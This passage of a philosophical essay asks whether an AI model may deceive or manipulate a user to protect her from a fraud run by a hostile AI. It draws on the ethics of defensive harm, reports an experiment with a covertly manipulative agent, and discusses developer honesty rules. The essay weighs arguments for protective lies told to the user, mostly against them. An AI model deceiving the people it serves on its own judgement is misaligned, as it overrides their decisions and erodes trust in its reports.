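During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to mislead the Germans about where their flying bombs were landing, so that more would miss the centre of London and fall on less crowded districts. Burri (2015) uses the case in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* to ask when a government may expose some of its people to more risk to reduce the risk to others. A company with a million users is more like that government than like the person in front of the trolley. If it deflects a hostile system from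 Mara to another customer, it can't appeal to her partiality towards herself, because it also owes the other customer protection.

### Innocent threats, obstructors and shields

Some people are neither attackers nor clearly bystanders. In Thomson's example of an innocent threat, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself by moving your awning, which will deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson thinks you may do so. The falling man is not at fault and isn't doing anything, but she thinks that he will violate your right not to be killed if he lands on you, and that he therefore has no right that you not kill him.

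Critics object that a falling stone would then violate your rights too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Thomson could restrict her claim to moral agents, who can fail in a duty without doing anything, as you do when you forget to meet a friend for lunch. But this creates a problem with people who merely block an escape. Helen Frowe argues that someone who maliciously blocks your way out of a fire is liable to defensive harm. If violating a right requires neither fault nor action, someone who blocks your way innocently should be liable too, yet Thomson holds that you may not kill the man on the bridge.

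Michael Otsuka and McMahan reject her view of the falling man. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) summarises an argument that each published independently in 1994. It is normally wrong to kill an innocent bystander to save one person, and someone who isn't responsible for the threat he poses doesn't differ from a bystander in any way that matters. Killing him to save one person is therefore normally wrong too. McMahan applies this to a child of about twelve whom an army has abducted, lied to and drugged. The child is about to kill a soldier fighting for a just cause. McMahan admits that, on the common-sense view, the soldier may shoot.

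Frowe replies that killing a bystander uses him, whereas killing an innocent threat only removes him. McMahan answers with a hiker on a narrow bridge that you must cross to escape a murderer. Shaking her off the bridge would remove her without using her, and it still seems wrong. Frowe doesn't count the hiker as a bystander, because her presence endangers you. McMahan thinks this is only a difference in terminology. Frowe agrees that you may not kill the hiker to save one person, so McMahan can make his argument about people like her without calling them bystanders.

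That seems right, and it means we can't settle what the assistant may do to Mara by deciding what to call her. It also limits how far a defender can rely on the fact that Dislodge only removes an obstacle, because removing someone may be easier to justify than using them but still needs a justification.

McMahan adapts cases about innocent shields from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins. In one, a murderer is about to shoot you, and if you shoot him, the bullet will go through him and kill an innocent woman behind him. In another, she is in front of him, and the bullet must pass through her to reach him. In a third, your gun is too weak to shoot through her, so you have to shoot her out of the way before you can shoot him. Her death is a side effect in the first case, while shooting her is a step in your plan in the third, although she is equally innocent in both.

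Burri takes a middle position on innocent threats. She argues that justice gives the potential victim reason to treat her own interests as on a par with the threat's, and calls the conflict between them a toss-up.

### Quong's prerogative

Quong thinks the unconscious falling man can't violate your rights any more than a boulder can. In Public Ethics Radio's *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he explains why you may still kill the man. He argues that morality has to leave some room for people to give their own lives more weight than those lives have from an impersonal point of view. The falling man still has a right not to be killed, but this prerogative lets you infringe it. He has the same prerogative, so he may defend himself against you if he can, whereas a murderer may not.

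Without a limit, the prerogative would also let you grab a passer-by and hold him in front of you to stop a bullet. Quong finds this impermissible, and says everyone he has discussed such cases with does too. He thinks the prerogative doesn't extend to opportunistic harm, such as using the passer-by's body, because it is so much worse than eliminative harm, such as killing the falling man.

The hiker on the bridge is a problem for him too, because you would have been safe if she had not been there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of such prerogatives have added principles to protect people like her, but that their verdicts are still revisionary in many cases.

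It isn't obvious that the assistant could claim Mara's prerogative on her behalf. Thomson thinks there is no such prerogative. She argues that whatever I may do to save my own life, I may also do to save someone I love, and that if love gave me this permission, nobody would be permitted to defend a man too boring to be loved. On her view, a third party may generally do whatever the victim may do. Her one reservation is that defending someone can be "barging in", since we should let people fight their own battles and even lose some of them. She doesn't think we should let them lose their lives, but losing $40,000 might be the kind of defeat she has in mind.

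Philosophers who extend the prerogative to people close to the victim disagree about whether the victim can transfer it to someone else. An assistant might be like a lawyer, who puts a client's interests ahead of a stranger's without being fond of the client. Mara might then be able to authorise the assistant to favour her over strangers, though no more than she may favour herself.

That would not help it justify what it does to Mara. Quong's prerogative gives one person's interests extra weight against another's, but in Scare and Relay the savings and the harm are both Mara's. Doubling the weight of her interests doubles the importance of her week of fear as well as that of her $40,000. The prerogative could matter in Crossfire if the notice also misled a neighbour. But if the assistant lied to the neighbour so that he would pass on the story about the audit, it would be using him, and Quong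 would withhold the prerogative.

### Where Mara fits

Mara is not liable to defensive harm. McMahan argues that even a careful driver whose car goes out of control can be liable, because she knowingly took a small risk with other people's lives. Mara has risked only her own money. It might be fair for her to bear the loss if the fraud succeeds, but that gives nobody permission to frighten her. Another sign that she is not liable is that she may resist by uninstalling the assistant, whereas Thomson thinks the man in the truck may not shoot back at you.

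Mara looks a little like the falling man, because her own payment will cause the loss. But the loss will be hers, and she doesn't violate her own rights by making a bad investment, so Thomson's reason for allowing you to deflect the falling man doesn't apply. It would apply if Mara were about to recommend the scheme to her sister, since she would then be an innocent threat to her sister's savings. Otsuka and McMahan could say that she kept all her rights even then. A mild lie to her might still be justified as the lesser evil, because it would do her little harm compared with what her sister stood to lose.

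Mara more closely resembles a shield. The attack works through her trust and her decisions, so it is hard to fight the hostile system without affecting her. In Crossfire, she is like the woman behind the murderer, whom the bullet hits after it has stopped him. In Dislodge, one of her beliefs is in the way, rather like the hiker on the bridge. But the woman and the hiker are in the way of somebody else's rescue, while Mara is also the person being rescued.

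Mara isn't a bystander to the fraud by Thomson's definition, because she plays far too large a part in it. She still has the same protection as a bystander, because bystanders keep their rights by having done nothing to lose them, and the same is true of her.

Mara is most unlike a bystander in that she gains from the defence, whereas a stranger in the trolley's new path does not. Thomson's verdicts are a poor guide to Scare and Relay for this reason, and because they are about killing. In Rodin's *Justifying Harm* (2011), a man rushing to save an infant from falling over a precipice knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. The man is justified, although the bystander had nothing to do with the danger and gains nothing. So even if Mara had all the protection of a bystander, the assistant might sometimes be justified in causing her a small harm.

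In Decoy, by contrast, the assistant does use a bystander. Thomson points out that being a bystander is relative to a situation. Mara is the victim of the fraud against her, but she has no part in the danger to the hostile system's other targets. The assistant keeps her talking so that investigators can save them, while her own savings are at risk.

### Rescuers who endanger the people they rescue

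Humanitarian intervention is a closer comparison for the other cases. Suppose an army crosses a border to stop a militia from massacring villagers, and some of the army's shells kill villagers. The dead were not attacking anyone, but it would be odd to call them bystanders, because the operation was carried out for their sake.

In his work on war, McMahan argues that rescuers may expose the people they are trying to save to more side-effect harm than they may impose on bystanders. Part of the reason is that the people being rescued can expect to gain overall. Suppose each villager has a one-in-five chance of dying if nobody comes. If the army comes, the chance falls to one in twenty, which includes a one-in-fifty chance that the army's own shells will kill her. She would be foolish to turn the army away because of the shells. A farmer on the safe side of the border has no such reason to accept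 the same risk from them. The other part of the reason is that soldiers already risking their lives for the villagers may not have to accept every further risk that would make the villagers slightly safer.

The point about expected gains applies well to Crossfire, where Mara is misled and keeps her savings. Her case is easier to justify than the villagers', because a villager who dies has lost everything even if the intervention improved her prospects. A neighbour who reads the same notice but isn't in danger is in the farmer's position, so the assistant needs a stronger justification for misleading him. The point about the rescuers' own risk gives the assistant much less support, since it isn't risking its life. The company might save money if its assistant lied instead of paying staff to help users, but that saving is hardly comparable to a soldier avoiding being shot.

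McMahan's argument is about side effects. To see whether it extends to using people, suppose the army tells the villagers that it will attack from the north, knowing that the militia will question them and that they will sincerely repeat the story. The militia moves north and the army attacks from the south. This is Relay on a larger scale. If the questioning exposes each villager to the same one-in-fifty risk that the shells did, and the rescue makes her just as much safer, then her prospects are the same under both plans. She therefore has as much reason to want this plan as the other one, even though the risk now comes from being used rather than from a side effect.

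But we have to do the calculation for each person separately. If the army gives the false plan to one villager and sends her towards the militia, she may face a one-in-two chance of being shot so that the others can live. The average villager is much safer, but she is worse off than if nobody had come, so the argument doesn't justify using her. Nor does it justify using Mara in Decoy if the trace does little for her and the extra conversation puts her savings at risk. In Relay, she can expect to gain far more than she loses.

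The argument therefore seems to extend to using someone for her own benefit, at least as far as harm is concerned. It doesn't show that the army may decide what the villagers will believe. A family that hears a false report of an attack from the north might flee south into the fighting. The army can count that danger among the risks, but the family could also complain that it had to make a life-or-death decision on the basis of a lie. Mara could make a similar but milder complaint.

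The argument also depends on people not having refused the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman in which a man is beating his five adult children. Four competently refuse your help and one wants it. Many people think you may harm the man to stop him. McMahan and others conclude that you may rescue a group as long as some of its members don't validly refuse. Jonathan Parry holds the stricter view that the benefit to anyone who validly refuses doesn't count towards justifying the harm. On his view, if stopping a murderer would save five people but kill a bystander, and saving fewer than five wouldn't justify that death, the rescue is wrong if one of the five validly refuses.

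On Parry's view, if the lonelier Mara understands the risk and refuses help, the assistant can't count protecting her savings as a reason to lie to her. Since she is the only user to protect, it has little other reason to lie. The original Mara's refusal rests on false beliefs about her friend, so its validity is doubtful. Suppose instead that a company wants to protect a thousand users with one false notice, and three of them have validly refused. The company may still have enough reason to protect the rest, but it has to treat misleading those three as it would treat misleading the neighbour.

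### What the assistant owes afterwards

Rodin thinks the man with the bruised ribs has a claim to an apology or compensation, even though his rescuer did the right thing. A villain has no such claim if you have to kill him to save his victim, and neither does his estate. If the assistant justifiably infringes Mara's rights, she is in the position of the man with the bruised ribs, except that he knows what happened to him. She can't ask for an apology or compensation until she finds out that the assistant lied, so disclosure has to come first.

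Disclosure can also end part of the harm, because the assistant can correct a false belief in a sentence, which it couldn't do for a bruised rib. Once the danger is over, protecting her no longer justifies leaving the belief in place. She should learn what was false, when the assistant said it and why, so that she can cancel the solicitor and tell her neighbour that the bank isn't auditing anyone. After Dislodge, there is no false belief to correct, but she still needs to know how she came to doubt the profits so that she can check whether the doubt is justified.

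It is less clear whether Mara has a claim to compensation, because she is already $40,000 better off than she would otherwise have been. If a lifeguard breaks a swimmer's finger while pulling her out of the sea, she can hardly expect him to pay the doctor's bill, though a man he knocked over on the beach might. It seems to matter whether the harm was an unavoidable part of the rescue. If Mara paid a solicitor $300 because the assistant waited a week to tell her that the story about the homes was false, the company should repay her, since she would have avoided the bill if the assistant had told her on the day the danger ended. If the notice in Crossfire made the neighbour miss a day's paid work, he has a stronger claim than Mara does, because he gained nothing.

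Paying afterwards doesn't show that the company was entitled to act as it did. And someone entitled to compensation for a harm doesn't always have a right to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of homeowners who are entitled to compensation when their houses are demolished for a new road, but may not stop the demolition by force. If the assistant drove away the lonelier Mara's friend against her informed wishes, there may be nothing she wants that the company can pay for.

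The company's promise to protect Mara also affects how serious the infringement is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems a greater wrong to be harmed by someone with a special duty to protect you, such as a parent or a police officer, and Rodin includes existing duties of care among the things that affect how much harm a person may justifiably inflict. The promise that gives the assistant a reason to step in therefore also gives Mara more reason to object to how it does so. An apology from the assistant may mean little to her if she doubts that it can regret anything, but the company can apologise for deceiving her while maintaining that it had to. She may trust the assistant less once she knows, and the company should have considered that loss of trust before it allowed the lie, because it can't use it as a reason to keep the lie secret.

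## Whether an honest defence would do instead

Suppose you can stop a mugger either by shouting to a police officer or by breaking the mugger's arm, and both are certain to work. You should shout, even though the mugger is liable to defensive harm. Under the necessity condition, a defensive harm is unjustified if a less harmful defence would work about as well. If this condition protects muggers, it also protects Mara, who has done nothing to lose her rights.

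The words "about as well" matter because, if only equally effective alternatives counted, you would be allowed to break the mugger's arm to raise your chance of keeping your wallet from 79% to 80%. A better test is whether the extra protection is worth the extra harm. Anyone who accepts the means principle will give that harm more weight when the assistant uses Mara, so Scare and Relay need a bigger advantage over the honest options than Crossfire does.

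### The honest options

The assistant can warn Mara that her friend is a fraud and show her the evidence. It can point out the friend's tactics, such as mentioning a deadline whenever Mara hesitates. It can filter her messages with her knowledge, replacing any request for money with a visible notice. It can openly hold the payment for two days, or call in someone she trusts, such as her daughter.

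Honest defences can still harm Mara. The daughter may learn things that Mara wanted to keep private, and the delay overrides Mara's decision for two days unless she agreed to it beforehand. The lonelier Mara could object to both, but she could at least complain about them at the time, which she couldn't do about Relay.

A lie could still meet the necessity condition if every honest option were dangerous, for example because the hostile system would publish Mara's photographs once it guessed that she knew.

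### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lie would stop 80% of payments like Mara's, an open delay 78% and an honest warning 60%. The expected loss is the chance that the payment goes through multiplied by $40,000, which is $8,000 with the lie, $8,800 with the delay and $16,000 with the warning. The lie therefore reduces the expected loss by $8,000 compared with the warning, but by only $800 compared with the delay. The necessity condition requires the second comparison, because the delay is the best honest option.

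That $800 represents a two-percentage-point better chance of keeping all her savings. If a thousand users were in Mara's position, the assistant would lie to all of them so that twenty more could keep their money. Some people would accept being misled about a bank audit for a day in exchange for that improvement, but fewer would accept a week of believing that they might lose their home.

The assistant can also combine honest options, such as a delay and a warning. The delay alone lets 22% of payments through, so a warning during the delay would only have to stop one in eleven of those to match the lie. If the two defences failed independently, only 8.8% of payments would go through, and the expected loss would fall to $3,520. They probably don't fail independently, since people who ignore warnings may also be the ones who wait out a delay. A defender of lying could also add a delay to the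 lie, so we need to know how much the lie adds to the best honest combination.

The figures also depend on the assistant being right about the fraud. Suppose that in 100 of the thousand cases the investment is sound. With an open delay, those 100 people can still pay two days later. But the story in Scare would frighten people away from a sound investment about as easily as from a fraudulent one, so it might put off 80 of the 100 for good. It would save only 18 more of the 900 real victims than the delay would. Relay does better here, because an honest friend has no reason to disappear on hearing about an audit.

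The assistant's honest options depend partly on the company. If the company never built a way to delay payments, the best honest option may be the warning, and lying would gain $8,000. Mara shouldn't lose her savings because of the company's choice, so the assistant has a better case for lying. But that doesn't justify the company leaving the delay out of the next version.

### Experiments with honest warnings

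*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested what happens when a chat window labels an AI agent's manipulative tactics. 488 people in the United States asked an agent for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained how it might be influencing them. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

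Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the view the agent was promoting, and those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, 78% less. (The match with the invented figure for the delay is a coincidence.) This fits the finding by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues that private warnings roughly halved a manipulative adviser's success.

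But results varied widely around that small average, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points among participants who saw the warnings. The warnings also changed people's opinions of the agent's ethics and intentions more than their plans to follow its advice. Mara might likewise agree that her friend is pushy and pay anyway. The warned participants didn't push back at all in 40.5% of their messages, and they challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%.

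The interface also took its labels from the manipulative agent's own plan, which Mara's assistant would not have. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. This makes it harder to name tactics reliably, but it doesn't justify lying, because an assistant that can't recognise manipulation also can't tell when to respond with manipulation of its own. Mara's assistant could avoid the problem by warning her about facts, such as that nobody can withdraw money from the platform.

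How the assistant words and times a warning probably matters too. The study cites earlier findings that disclosing an adviser's bias made some people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, and that people stopped noticing repeated warnings. Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people, who rarely used a side panel listing every tactic and preferred short tags attached to the messages. Most wanted to keep talking without repeated interruptions.

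These results come from conditions very different from Mara's. The experiment lasted one session and measured what participants believed, not whether they sent money. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the researchers couldn't see whether a warning would make people leave, which is what Mara most needs to do. Neither this study nor the one by Wachowiak and colleagues compared honest warnings with protective lies, and neither tested a delay on someone about to send her savings to a friend she had known for several weeks. The lie could therefore work much better than the delay, or worse.

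The lack of evidence counts against lying, because someone who intends to harm an innocent person needs good reason to think that a milder defence won't work. Companies could also gather much of the missing evidence honestly, by comparing different warnings and delays among customers who have agreed to them.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a higher standard of honesty than most people expect of each other. It rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. Claude should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Honesty isn't on Anthropic's list of absolute constraints, but the company wants it to work almost like one. An assistant that followed this rule would presumably refuse both to post the notice in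 Crossfire and to tell the lies in Scare and Relay.

The rules on manipulation let Claude appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which allows the true story about the woman who lost her savings but not the invented one about the homes. Claude may not influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, which seems to rule out Dislodge if it works by making a word feel wrong.

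Anthropic also suggests treating it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out. The original Mara might be grateful for Relay, so Relay doesn't clearly fail this test. But Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and the story about the audit breaks that rule no matter how she would feel about it.

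Claude's general rules on honesty are stricter than the minimum protections that businesses deploying it can't remove. One of those protections is that Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users "against their own interests". That wording seems to leave room for protective manipulation, since the assistant is trying to serve Mara's interests, but the general rules still apply.

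Anthropic's main reason for wanting Claude to be honest is that people need to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Anthropic therefore suggests treating a response as a policy and imagining a thousand different users sending the same message.

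Anthropic also gives Claude reasons to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Claude often has limited context, can't always check what people tell it, and may be the target of deception meant to trigger a harmful intervention. For example, a jealous former partner might plant evidence that the man Mara is seeing is a fraudster. If the assistant warns her openly, she can correct the mistake by explaining that she has known him for years, but she has no chance to do so if it frightens her with an invented story. Anthropic generally prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make risky choices about their own lives, so the assistant should probably warn the lonelier Mara and then let her decide.

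One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent the company's models from causing serious harm to users or others. This goal doesn't obviously permit a model to lie to Mara to protect her, because the fraudsters would cause her loss, not the model. When goals conflict, OpenAI instructs its models to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. Describing an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In Scare, the assistant does have an agenda, although it is to protect Mara.

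Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as these documents describe. The rules are also partly about what a company can safely allow a system to do in millions of conversations, so a lie that breaks them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Whether protective lies would ruin honest warnings

Anthropic's concern about trust suggests an argument against lying that doesn't depend on the means principle. Honest warnings work only if Mara believes them. If she knows that her assistant lies whenever it thinks she is in danger, she has reason to doubt its warnings of danger. A policy of lying to protect her could therefore make honest warnings less effective.

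Even a small loss of trust could outweigh what the lies achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's assistant deals with 1,000 attempted frauds a year. It lies in the 100 hardest cases, which saves two more people than an open delay would, and gives honest warnings in the other 900. If users' doubts reduce the success rate of those warnings from 60% to 59%, nine more people lose their savings.

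A defender of lying could answer that the warnings would still be informative. If Mara knows that the assistant exaggerates only when it believes she is in danger, she can infer from the story about the homes that it believes she is in danger now, and that may be all she needs to know. But she would have to rely entirely on the assistant's judgement, because she couldn't trust the facts it gave in support. That would make it hard for her to judge whether her friend is right when the friend tells her that the assistant is faulty. An honest assistant could point to facts that she can check, and to its record of telling her the truth.

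The defender could also suggest keeping the policy secret. But the assistant owes Mara an explanation once the danger is over, and she will probably tell other people.

There is some evidence that distrust of one AI system spreads to others. At the end of the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the researchers told everyone that the agent had been manipulating them. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general was then lower than before the study, whether or not they had seen the warnings. That agent was working against them, so a protective lie might do less damage. Honest warnings may also reduce trust, since participants who had seen them lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. If Mara's assistant keeps telling her that a chatbot is manipulating her, she may start to doubt the assistant too.

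The argument from trust doesn't support the complaint that the assistant uses Mara. She could lose confidence in it just as easily after Crossfire, when she learns that it posted a false notice where she would read it. Readers who think only outcomes matter can accept the argument without accepting premise (4).

The best reply is that trust can survive rare exceptions that people have agreed to. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes a strict personal code about lying that allows a good joke if it is harmless and the truth comes out within minutes. Someone who knows about that exception can still believe thezvi about anything serious. Similarly, if Mara has authorised false statements only about banking procedures, she has no new reason to doubt a warning about her friend.

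Anthropic's rules might allow such an arrangement, because Claude doesn't violate them by lying to a user who has asked it to. But the exemption is for statements that both sides know aren't sincere. When Mara hears about the audit in June, she won't know it is the kind of lie she asked for in January. It is unclear whether a request made months earlier would be enough.

The reply shows that a company could allow some protective lies without making every warning worthless, but it doesn't justify lying to users who never agreed. Even with consent, some of the damage would reach other people, because a customer who hears that the company's assistant tricked a user may not hear that the user had asked it to. The company could limit that damage by publishing the exact terms of the exception and how often its assistants use it. If they used it hundreds of times a month, users could reasonably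 ask whether the assistants had tried a delay first.
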